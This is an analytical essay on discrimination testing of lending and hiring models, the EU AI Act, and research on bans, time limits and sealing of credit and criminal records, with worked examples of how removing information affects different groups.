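Lenders have tested their models for discrimination for decades, mostly out of public view. Black and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators about this testing. Everyone who worked for an institution covered by fair-lending law described a team responsible for it. Employers often lack such a team.

Most lenders test their models in broadly the same way. They first rate how much a model affects customers, then check its inputs and rule out any that stand in for race or another protected characteristic. Some firms keep red, yellow and green lists for inputs. For the riskiest models, lenders compare outcomes between groups, using impact ratios among other measures. They mostly don't know their customers' race, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses.

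If a model has a disparate impact, the team looks for a less discriminatory one that predicts almost as well. The usual method is to remove one input at a time and retrain. Suppose a model has an impact ratio of 0.74, and 4% of the people it approves default. Removing length of residence raises the ratio to 0.81 and the default rate to 4.1%. The lender has to decide whether the improvement is worth the extra defaults. A few firms built thousands of alternative models and chose the fairest of those that performed within 1% or 2% of the best.

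The main motive for testing was fear of the examiners, whose routine inspections worried interviewees more than lawsuits did. One vendor said, "no one does this stuff out of the good and kindness of their heart". Regular testing did not happen in insurance, where one interviewee saw no requirement to test.

The interviews also show how a lender can test diligently without changing much. Executives may overrule the fair-lending team, and many would not accept any loss of accuracy. One interviewee found this inconsistent, because the same firms let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it. Many lenders also kept race data from the people who built the models, for fear of seeming to use race in lending decisions. The builders could learn that their model had failed and had to be changed, but not what was wrong with it.

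Firms closely matched their testing to examiners' interests. They focused on race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that, although the law also protects other characteristics. One lawyer's firm often skipped statistical tests on models that used ordinary credit data because it expected to be able to justify those models. The interviewees included no one from a smaller lender or a state regulator, and they may have described their own work generously, so practice elsewhere could be worse.

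After the interviews, the CFPB first stopped bias reviews based only on statistics and then removed disparate impact from Regulation B. Lenders still run a legal risk, because courts have consistently held that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself forbids disparate impact. But if the interviewees were right about their employers' motives, lenders will do less testing now that examiners have lost interest and a lawsuit is only a distant risk.

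### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 lists software for selecting job applicants or assessing a person's creditworthiness as high-risk. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, so an employer or vendor can't avoid the classification by claiming that the software plays only a minor part, as they might in New York. Tenant screening for private landlords is not on the list, though a tenant score that measures creditworthiness may be.

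The provider, usually the vendor, has most of the duties. It must manage the system's risks, examine its training and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination, keep technical records, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The employer or lender must monitor how the system works, tell applicants that it is in use, and assign competent people to oversee it. Lenders must also assess a credit-scoring system's effect on people's fundamental rights before first using it, a duty most private employers do not have.

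The Act does not prescribe an impact ratio or require anyone to publish one. Providers of hiring and credit systems generally certify their own compliance, without an outside auditor. But national authorities can demand documents and data, and if they use that power, the Act resembles fair-lending supervision more than New York's law.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers have postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, applicants in Europe will rely mainly on the GDPR and ordinary discrimination law.

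### Who is able to find a problem

Three groups examined pymetrics and reached different conclusions. The company's own researchers pooled all the applications and found no troubling differences. Outside academics whom the company funded inspected seven models and confirmed that pymetrics had built them to avoid adverse impact in training. Bommasani and colleagues studied the outcomes of real applicants for 1,746 positions and found adverse impact in many of them. All three could be right, since a model that treats groups equally in training data may not do so among the people who later apply.

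| Who tests | What they can see | What they have reason to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's own staff | The model, its data and the alternatives the firm rejected | Results that would cost money or help a plaintiff |
| An auditor the firm hires | Whatever the firm provides | Problems outside the contract, or serious enough to lose the client |
| A regulator | Whatever it has the power and staff to demand, at many firms | Firms that nobody complains about, and harms its political leaders do not care about |
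| Outside researchers | Public documents, or data that a vendor volunteers | Little by choice, but the worst vendors are unlikely to volunteer |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that New York City's rules largely let hired auditors decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor who wants repeat business will probably not insist on the evidence most likely to embarrass the client. An auditor working for one employer also cannot find out whether the applicants that employer rejected were rejected everywhere else, because those records belong to other employers. Only the vendor, or someone with access to its data, can check that.

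A regulator could demand such data from every large vendor, and Bommasani and colleagues recommend that agencies try. They also suggest that legislators consider giving researchers a right of access, as the EU has done for very large online platforms. Their own access depended on the goodwill of pymetrics. The contract did not let the company veto the findings, but it gave the company 30 days to review a draft for confidential information and a chance to start fixing any problems before publication. The researchers expect that other vendors, having seen the results, may be less willing to share data.

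## Deciding which information firms may use

If testing shows that credit histories keep one group of applicants out of work more often than another, a legislature can require employers to tell applicants about the credit check, or it can ban the check. By 2018 eleven US states had restricted employers' use of credit reports, and many states and cities stop employers from asking about convictions on the application form. A ban spares applicants from having to find, understand and dispute a record. But employers that can't use the record will rely more on other information to choose whom to hire.

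### The economic case against secrets

In *An Economic Theory of Privacy* (1978), Posner argued that most personal privacy is concealment. He pointed out that people "sell" themselves to employers, lenders and even friends, and nobody thinks a seller of goods should be free to hide their defects. If a hospital cannot find out which bookkeepers have stolen from earlier employers, it will pay honest and dishonest ones the same and put some thieves in charge of its money. George Stigler, another Chicago economist, took a similar position in a 1980 journal issue, *The Law and Economics of Privacy*. Both thought that when people hide such facts, workers end up in the wrong jobs and loans go to the wrong borrowers.

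Posner would have protected secrets that reward effort, such as a company's methods, because firms would invest less in developing methods if rivals could copy them. He would also have protected private conversations, since people speak less freely when they expect an audience. But he saw no reason to protect plain facts about a person's health, income or past. Under his scheme, Dun & Bradstreet could have learned about the Austrian phone customer's finances while keeping its formula secret from her, but European law has moved in nearly the opposite direction.

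He was particularly critical of the FCRA's limits on reporting old information. If old debts were uninformative, he reasoned, lenders would ignore them, so a ban could only suppress useful facts. But a fact can be useful to the buyer and still do more harm than good overall. As the earlier arithmetic on doubtful matches showed, an employer gains by acting on a conviction that is probably somebody else's, because most of the harm falls on the applicant.

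Hermalin and Katz (2006), in *Privacy, property rights and efficiency*, showed that privacy can raise total welfare even if nobody values it for its own sake. One of their models concerns a monopolist that wants to know more about its customers. An invented example, which ignores the firm's costs, shows what can go wrong. A town's only lender serves two districts with ten people each. In the first, seven people would pay up to $100 in charges for a loan and three would pay up to $60. In the second, all ten would pay up to $60.

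If the lender doesn't know where people live, it charges $60, makes 20 loans and earns $1,200. Once it knows, it charges $100 in the first district and $60 in the second. It earns $1,300, but three people go without a loan that they value at more than it costs to provide. The total value of the loans falls from $1,480 to $1,300, with the lender gaining $100 and its customers losing $280.

In other cases the information helps both sides, because the firm can make an offer to someone it would otherwise have priced out. Hui and Png (2006), in *The Economics of Privacy*, conclude that welfare can rise and then fall as firms learn more, so firms may have too strong an incentive to collect data. Acquisti, Taylor and Wagman, in a survey also called *The Economics of Privacy*, found that theory and evidence point both ways and doubted that any single theory could cover every context.

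Hermalin and Katz also found that giving people control over their data may achieve nothing, because of the unravelling that makes optional checks hard to refuse. "The right to remain silent can be completely valueless," Katz says in Newswise's *Privacy and the Downside of the Right to Remain Silent*. He suggests that the solution may be to make silence compulsory for everyone.

### What happens when a signal disappears

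Banning employers from using some information can hurt the people the ban is meant to help, even if they are as good as everyone else. Suppose applicants come from two equally large groups, A and B. Quality has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 in both groups, and employers hire anyone whose expected quality is above 1. Employers have two signals, a credit report and an interview, each of which equals the applicant's true quality plus random noise. The noise in credit reports has a variance of 1 for both groups. The noise in interviews has a variance of 1 for A but 4 for B, perhaps because interviewers understand people like themselves better.

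A sensible employer weights each signal by one divided by its noise variance and the group's average by 1. Expected quality is then (credit + interview)/3 for someone in A and (credit + interview/4)/2.25 for someone in B.

If the law bans credit reports, expected quality becomes interview/2 for group A and interview/5 for group B. An applicant from A then needs an interview result above 2 to be hired, while an applicant from B needs one above 5, which hardly anyone in B achieves.

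| Share of applicants hired | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Credit report and interview | 11.0% | 9.0% |
| Interview only | 7.9% | 1.3% |
| Interview only, same total number of hires as before | 15.0% | 5.0% |

The second row assumes that employers leave a job empty if no applicant meets their standard. In the third row, they have to fill the same number of jobs, so they lower the standard to about 0.73, and A gains what B loses.

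So far credit reports have been equally favourable to both groups. Suppose instead that people in B have credit results 1.5 points lower than equally good people in A, perhaps because their families had less money to help them through a bad month. Employers that know this can add the 1.5 points back, which leaves the first two rows of the table unchanged. Employers that don't adjust the results hire only 1.3% of B, the same as under a ban. They hire 0.6% if the gap is 2 points, so a ban doubles B's chances, and 2.6% if it is 1 point, so a ban halves them.

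The example suggests that a group's worse average credit, which campaigners for bans often point out, is not enough to justify a ban. It also matters whether employers already allow for the difference and how well they can judge the group by other means.

A ban can also hurt a group whose members are less qualified on average. *No More Credit Score* (Clifford and Shoag 2016) describes a model in which credit is the only signal and the hiring standard lies between the two groups' averages. If the standard is 1 and the averages are 1.5 and 0.5, with the same variances as before, employers who see credit reports hire 76% of the stronger group and 24% of the weaker. Without the reports, employers know only the averages, so they hire everyone in the stronger group and reject everyone in the weaker, including its best workers.

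### The bans on employer credit checks

*Deleting a Signal* (Bartik and Nelson, 2025) found that state bans on pre-employment credit checks reduced Black job-seekers' job-finding rate by 3 percentage points. Black workers who did get jobs became 4 points more likely to lose them involuntarily. According to an abstract of the first version, quoted in Public Citizen's *The racial effects of pre-employment credit screening*, the study used the Current Population Survey and state unemployment-insurance records. It compared workers by place, date and type of job, since the bans did not cover everyone.

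Bartik and Nelson offer the same explanation as the example. They estimate that the noise in employers' other screening tools, such as interviews, has a standard deviation about 60% higher for Black than for white applicants. In the example, it was 100% higher for B. With 60% instead, a ban would cut hiring in B from 9.5% to 3.0%, still a much larger fall than in A.

Clifford and Shoag combined credit data with records of where people live and work to compare residents of the same neighbourhood who worked in places with and without a ban on employer credit checks. In neighbourhoods with an average credit score below 620, the bans raised employment by 1.9% to 3.3%, with the largest gains in government and better-paid jobs. But employment fell, in relative terms, in neighbourhoods with average scores between 630 and 650.

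They also searched 74 million online job advertisements to see what employers used instead. In areas with low credit scores, the share of advertisements requiring a degree or previous experience rose. This helps explain why people under 22 did relatively badly, since few of them have a degree or much work experience. Unemployment among Black people of prime working age rose by 1 percentage point compared with the change among white people.

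Employers may also advertise fewer jobs when credit checks are banned. *The Unintended Consequences of Employer Credit Check Bans for Labor Markets* (Cortes, Glover and Tasci, 2022) estimates that vacancies in occupations covered by the bans fell by 5.5% relative to exempt occupations in the same counties and to the same occupations nationally. The fall was larger in counties where many people had poor credit. The 2020 version of the paper reports that it was largest in routine jobs and smaller where employers commonly had other signals about applicants.

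However, comparing covered jobs with exempt jobs in the same county can overstate the loss of vacancies. If a county has 100 covered and 100 exempt vacancies, and three move from covered to exempt occupations, the gap is about 6% even though no vacancies have disappeared. The comparison with national figures partly guards against this.

*Who Benefits from Bans on Employer Credit Checks?* (Friedberg, Hynes and Pattison, 2021) provides the most favourable evidence for the bans. It uses a survey that followed households from 2008 to 2013 and asked whether they had recently been unable to meet essential expenses. Among job-seekers who answered yes, who were likely to have bad credit, the bans raised the job-finding rate by about 28%. For an average 26-week spell of unemployment, this means finding a job about seven weeks sooner and earning an extra $3,700.

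Several checks support the result. The improvement began only after the bans took effect, and it appeared only among people who had worked in the kinds of jobs the bans covered. Before the bans, 21.5% of distressed job-seekers in these states found work within three months, compared with 27.2% of other job-seekers. Afterwards, the groups did not clearly differ. Distressed people who found jobs were also less likely to lose them in the first year, the reverse of what Bartik and Nelson found for Black workers.

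Friedberg and colleagues found no significant effect on job-seekers who were not in financial distress, but they could not rule out a modest loss. The sample contained 2,888 spells of unemployment among financially distressed people and 7,361 among others. If both groups initially found work at similar rates, a fall of about 11% in the others' rate would have cancelled the distressed group's entire gain.

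*Employer Credit Checks* (Corbae and Glover, 2024) models the job and loan markets together. In the model, an unemployed worker with bad credit struggles to find a job, and without a job she cannot repair her credit. Banning employer credit checks ends this poverty trap. It shortens unemployment by an average of 13 days for low-productivity workers and lengthens it by 2 days for high-productivity workers.

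But the ban also removes a reason to repay debts, because defaulting no longer hurts people's job prospects. In American credit records, Corbae and Glover found that people with good scores (one standard deviation above average) became 1.1 percentage points more likely to fall behind on debts after a ban. In their model, lenders respond by charging more, which hurts borrowers outside the job market. Corbae and Glover set up the model to match the 28% gain, so its results for workers don't independently confirm that figure.

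### Why the studies differ

| Study | Whose outcomes | Main comparison | Result of a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartik and Nelson | Black job-seekers and new hires | Workers covered by bans and workers not covered | 3 points less job-finding, 4 points more job loss |
| Clifford and Shoag | Residents of neighbourhoods with low scores | Residents working in places with and without bans | Employment up 1.9–3.3% below a score of 620, relatively lower at 630–650 |
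| Cortes and colleagues | Employers' vacancies | Covered and exempt occupations | 5.5% fewer vacancies |
| Friedberg and colleagues | Job-seekers with money trouble | Distressed people in states with and without bans | 28% higher job-finding rate |
| Corbae and Glover | Workers and borrowers in a model | The same economy with and without checks | 13 days less unemployment for low-productivity workers, 2 more for others |

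The results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Suppose half of Black job-seekers have bad credit and gain 4 percentage points from a ban, while the other half have good credit and lose 10 because they can no longer show it (the 4 and the 10 are invented). The average loss is then 3 points, as in Bartik and Nelson, even though those with bad credit are better off, as in Friedberg and colleagues. The household survey included too few Black job-seekers in states with bans to test this directly.

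The studies also agree that the bans changed total employment very little. The bans mostly moved jobs from some people to others. Legislators have some reason to support a ban if they want to help people in debt, but they have reason to hesitate if they mainly want to reduce racial inequality.

It is less clear whether employers lose anything useful when they can't see credit reports. Friedberg and colleagues cite several studies that found little connection between credit reports and job performance, though reports might still predict rare events such as embezzlement. For *The Art of Deciding With Data*, Kiviat (2019) interviewed 57 hiring professionals, who struggled to make sense of credit reports without knowing the applicants' circumstances. A report can show an unpaid bill, but not whether illness or carelessness caused it. Still, Black workers hired without credit reports lost their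 jobs more often, which would be hard to explain if the reports contained no useful information.

All these estimates are for bans with broad exemptions. Every state exempted some jobs, commonly those in finance and management. The think tank Demos reported in 2016 that many laws exempted anyone who handled cash or had access to financial information, and that it could find no successful enforcement action under any of the laws. In many of these states, the hospital could still check the bookkeeper's credit because she would handle its money. A ban without exemptions could have larger effects in both directions.

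### Letting old records expire

A time limit is milder than a ban because employers can see a record for some years before they lose access to it. Sweden changed its limit almost by accident, and Bos, Breza and Liberman (2018) used the change to measure how much a bad credit record harms a worker in *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information*.

Swedish law required credit registries to delete the record of a missed payment after three years, but in practice they waited until 31 December of the third year. From October 2003, after a computer upgrade, they deleted each entry exactly three years after recording it. A default from February 2000 therefore stayed on file for three years and eight months, but one from February 2001 stayed for only three years. People who defaulted late in the year had the record for about three years under either system, so they served as a control group.

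Among the pawnshop customers studied, each extra year of negative information reduced employment by 3 percentage points and annual earnings by about $1,000. Their borrowing fell by only a quarter as much as their earnings. Employers' screening seems to explain most of the loss in employment and earnings. If a shortage of credit in the household had been the cause, spouses' income should have fallen too, but the 2016 version of the study found no effect on it.

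That version also found a problem that more disclosure could solve. Swedish lenders could see how many payments a person had missed, but employers saw only a flag showing that the person had missed at least one. Removing the flag helped people with few missed payments about as much as people with many, which suggests that employers had treated both groups alike. A person with one unpaid phone bill might have done better if employers had seen the full record.

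American research on old bankruptcies has found smaller or no effects on employment. Friedberg and colleagues note that those entries disappear only after seven to ten years, and that most of the people affected still have other bad marks on their files. The bankruptcy record may also have already hurt their job prospects by then.

The American time limits are in section 605 of the FCRA. When Posner attacked them, they barred reports of bankruptcies older than fourteen years and convictions older than seven. Congress has since shortened the limit for bankruptcies to ten years and abolished the one for convictions. The seven-year limit still covers arrests and debts in collection, though an arrest can be reported for longer if the time limit for bringing a case has not expired. For debts, the seven years start 180 days after the person first fell behind.

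None of these limits applies to jobs that pay $75,000 or more, or to loans and life insurance of $150,000 or more. The screening firm may report the bookkeeper's nine-year-old debt if the hospital offers her $76,000, but not if it offers $74,000. Congress set the salary figure in 1996 and did not link it to inflation, so the exception covers more ordinary jobs every year. The limits also don't apply to an old arrest that a recruiter finds on a court website.

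The lack of a federal time limit on reporting convictions is hard to reconcile with research on reoffending. In *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks* (2009), Blumstein and Nakamura followed people first arrested in New York State in 1980 and calculated how long they had to go without another arrest before their risk of one was no higher than that of other people the same age. For those first arrested at 18, this took 7.7 years after a robbery, 4.3 after an aggravated assault and 3.8 after a burglary. A thirty-year-old burglary conviction is therefore of little use in predicting another arrest, but federal law allows screening firms to report it. Some states are stricter, including California, which generally bars screening firms from reporting convictions after seven years.

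### Asking about convictions later

"Ban the box" laws remove the question about convictions from the application form. The employer can still ask later, usually after an interview or a conditional offer. The idea is that a manager who has met an applicant will be less inclined to reject him over an old conviction.

Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr sent about 15,000 fictitious applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after laws there banned questions about criminal records on job applications. They published the results in 2018 as *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*. At companies that had to remove the question, applicants with typically white names got 7% more replies than similar applicants with typically Black names before the laws took effect, and 43% more afterwards. Employers who could no longer see who had a record seem to have used race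 to guess.

The experiment measured whether employers replied to applicants, not whether they hired them. Doleac and Hansen's *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"* (2020) used the Current Population Survey and found that the laws reduced employment among young Black men without a college degree by 3.4 percentage points. Burton and Wasser later corrected errors in the data on where and when the laws were in force. With those corrections, the Current Population Survey still showed a similar effect, but the much larger American Community Survey no longer showed a clear one. The evidence that employers reply to fewer Black applicants is therefore stronger than the evidence that fewer Black men end up in work.

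Laws that delay questions about criminal records do not seem to have helped people with records much. Friedberg and colleagues cite two studies that found no increase in their employment, one of them Rose's (2021) study of Seattle. Friedberg and colleagues suggest that credit-check bans worked better because they stop employers from seeing the report, while these laws only delay the question. An employer determined to avoid people with convictions can still reject them after an interview.

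The delay still helps the bookkeeper. If the hospital sees the stranger's conviction only after offering her the job, she will know why it changed its mind, and she can dispute the record while the hospital still has a reason to wait for her.

### Sealing the record

Sealing or expunging a record goes further than delaying a question, since employers are never supposed to see the record. In *Expungement of Criminal Convictions* (2020), Prescott and Starr studied people in Michigan who had their convictions set aside. Within a year, their wages were more than 22% higher than expected from their earlier wage trend. But people had to apply, and only 6.5% of those eligible obtained a set-aside within five years. Those who applied may well have done so when their lives were already improving, or when they had a particular job in mind.

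Laws that clear records automatically avoid some of this selection, and the results are less encouraging. *Can You Erase the Mark of a Criminal Record?*, a 2024 paper by Agan, Garin and colleagues, found that clearing existing records did not, on average, improve people's work or earnings. The exception was work through gig platforms, which rely heavily on background checks. The researchers think a record may harm a career early on in ways that later removal cannot undo.

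Another possible explanation is that screening firms may still hold copies of the record in private databases. Suppose each firm fails to delete one sealed record in five, and someone applies to five employers that use different firms. The chance that at least one firm reports the record is about 67%. Nobody seems to have counted how many sealed records remain in private files, so the true failure rate could be much higher or lower.

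A leftover copy of a sealed record can do more harm than an ordinary record. In many states, people with a sealed conviction may legally tell an employer that they have no conviction. If a report then shows it, the employer may conclude that the applicant lied. Sealing laws therefore also need rules for copies, such as Pennsylvania's requirement that bulk buyers of court records delete expunged cases.

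### Models that work out what they may not see

The studies of bans mostly describe employers who replaced a missing fact with a crude proxy, such as race, a degree or years of experience. Software can combine hundreds of weaker clues. Acquisti and colleagues point out that a person who keeps a fact private may still reveal it by resembling people who disclosed it.

Something close to a credit score is easy to reconstruct from the details of an online purchase. *On the Rise of FinTechs* (Berg, Burg, Gombović and Puri, 2020) examined more than 250,000 purchases from a German online shop that let people pay later. Given one customer who defaulted and one who paid, a model using details such as device type, email provider and time of purchase ranked the defaulter as riskier 69.6% of the time, compared with 68.3% for a credit bureau's score. An employer barred from using credit reports could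 collect most of the same details from an online application form.

Free text also reveals a lot about its writer. In 2023, Staab and colleagues gave language models Reddit posts and asked them to guess facts such as the writer's income, location and sex. The best model's first guess was right up to 85% of the time, and models have improved greatly since. Nobody seems to have measured how often hiring software infers a conviction or a bad credit history, or how those inferences change the effect of banning such information.

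In the removed-signal example, suppose that after the ban a model estimates each person's credit result from other data, which raises the variance of the noise from 1 to 2.

| Share of applicants hired | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Credit report and interview | 11.0% | 9.0% |
| Inferred credit and interview | 9.8% | 6.3% |
| Interview only | 7.9% | 1.3% |

The inference undoes most of the ban's harm to B. It would also undo most of the benefit to someone in debt, because the employer would again have a good idea of who was in debt. The ban has less effect on everyone when the inference is more accurate.

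But the inference may be much worse for some people than for others. People with a prison record often have a gap in their employment history, and a model might associate such gaps with prison. The bookkeeper has a two-year gap because she was caring for a parent. If a law hides criminal records from the software, the model may treat her gap as a sign of prison, although an accurate criminal record would have shown that she has no convictions. The model may never produce a statement that she has been in prison, so she would have no false entry to dispute.

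Lawmakers can forbid particular sources of data. The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, for example, bars lenders from using health data or information from social networks to judge whether someone can repay a loan. An inspector can check compliance with such a rule from a list of the model's inputs, but can't tell from that list whether the permitted inputs, when combined, reveal the same information as the banned ones.

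Checking for that requires the forbidden data. An auditor who knows which applicants have criminal records could compare applicants with similar qualifications and see whether the model gives lower scores to the ones with records. An employer could not easily run this test if the law forbids it to collect the records, so a regulator or a trusted outsider would have to hold them. Many lenders already have a similar problem when they keep race data from the people who build their models.

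It may be easier to give employers better information. In the example, group B suffers because its interviews are so noisy. If the hospital replaced the interview with a bookkeeping test that was equally accurate for both groups, with a noise variance of 1, it would hire 7.9% of each group under a ban on credit reports. B's rate would still be lower than the 9.0% it had at the start, but it would fall far less than under a ban alone.
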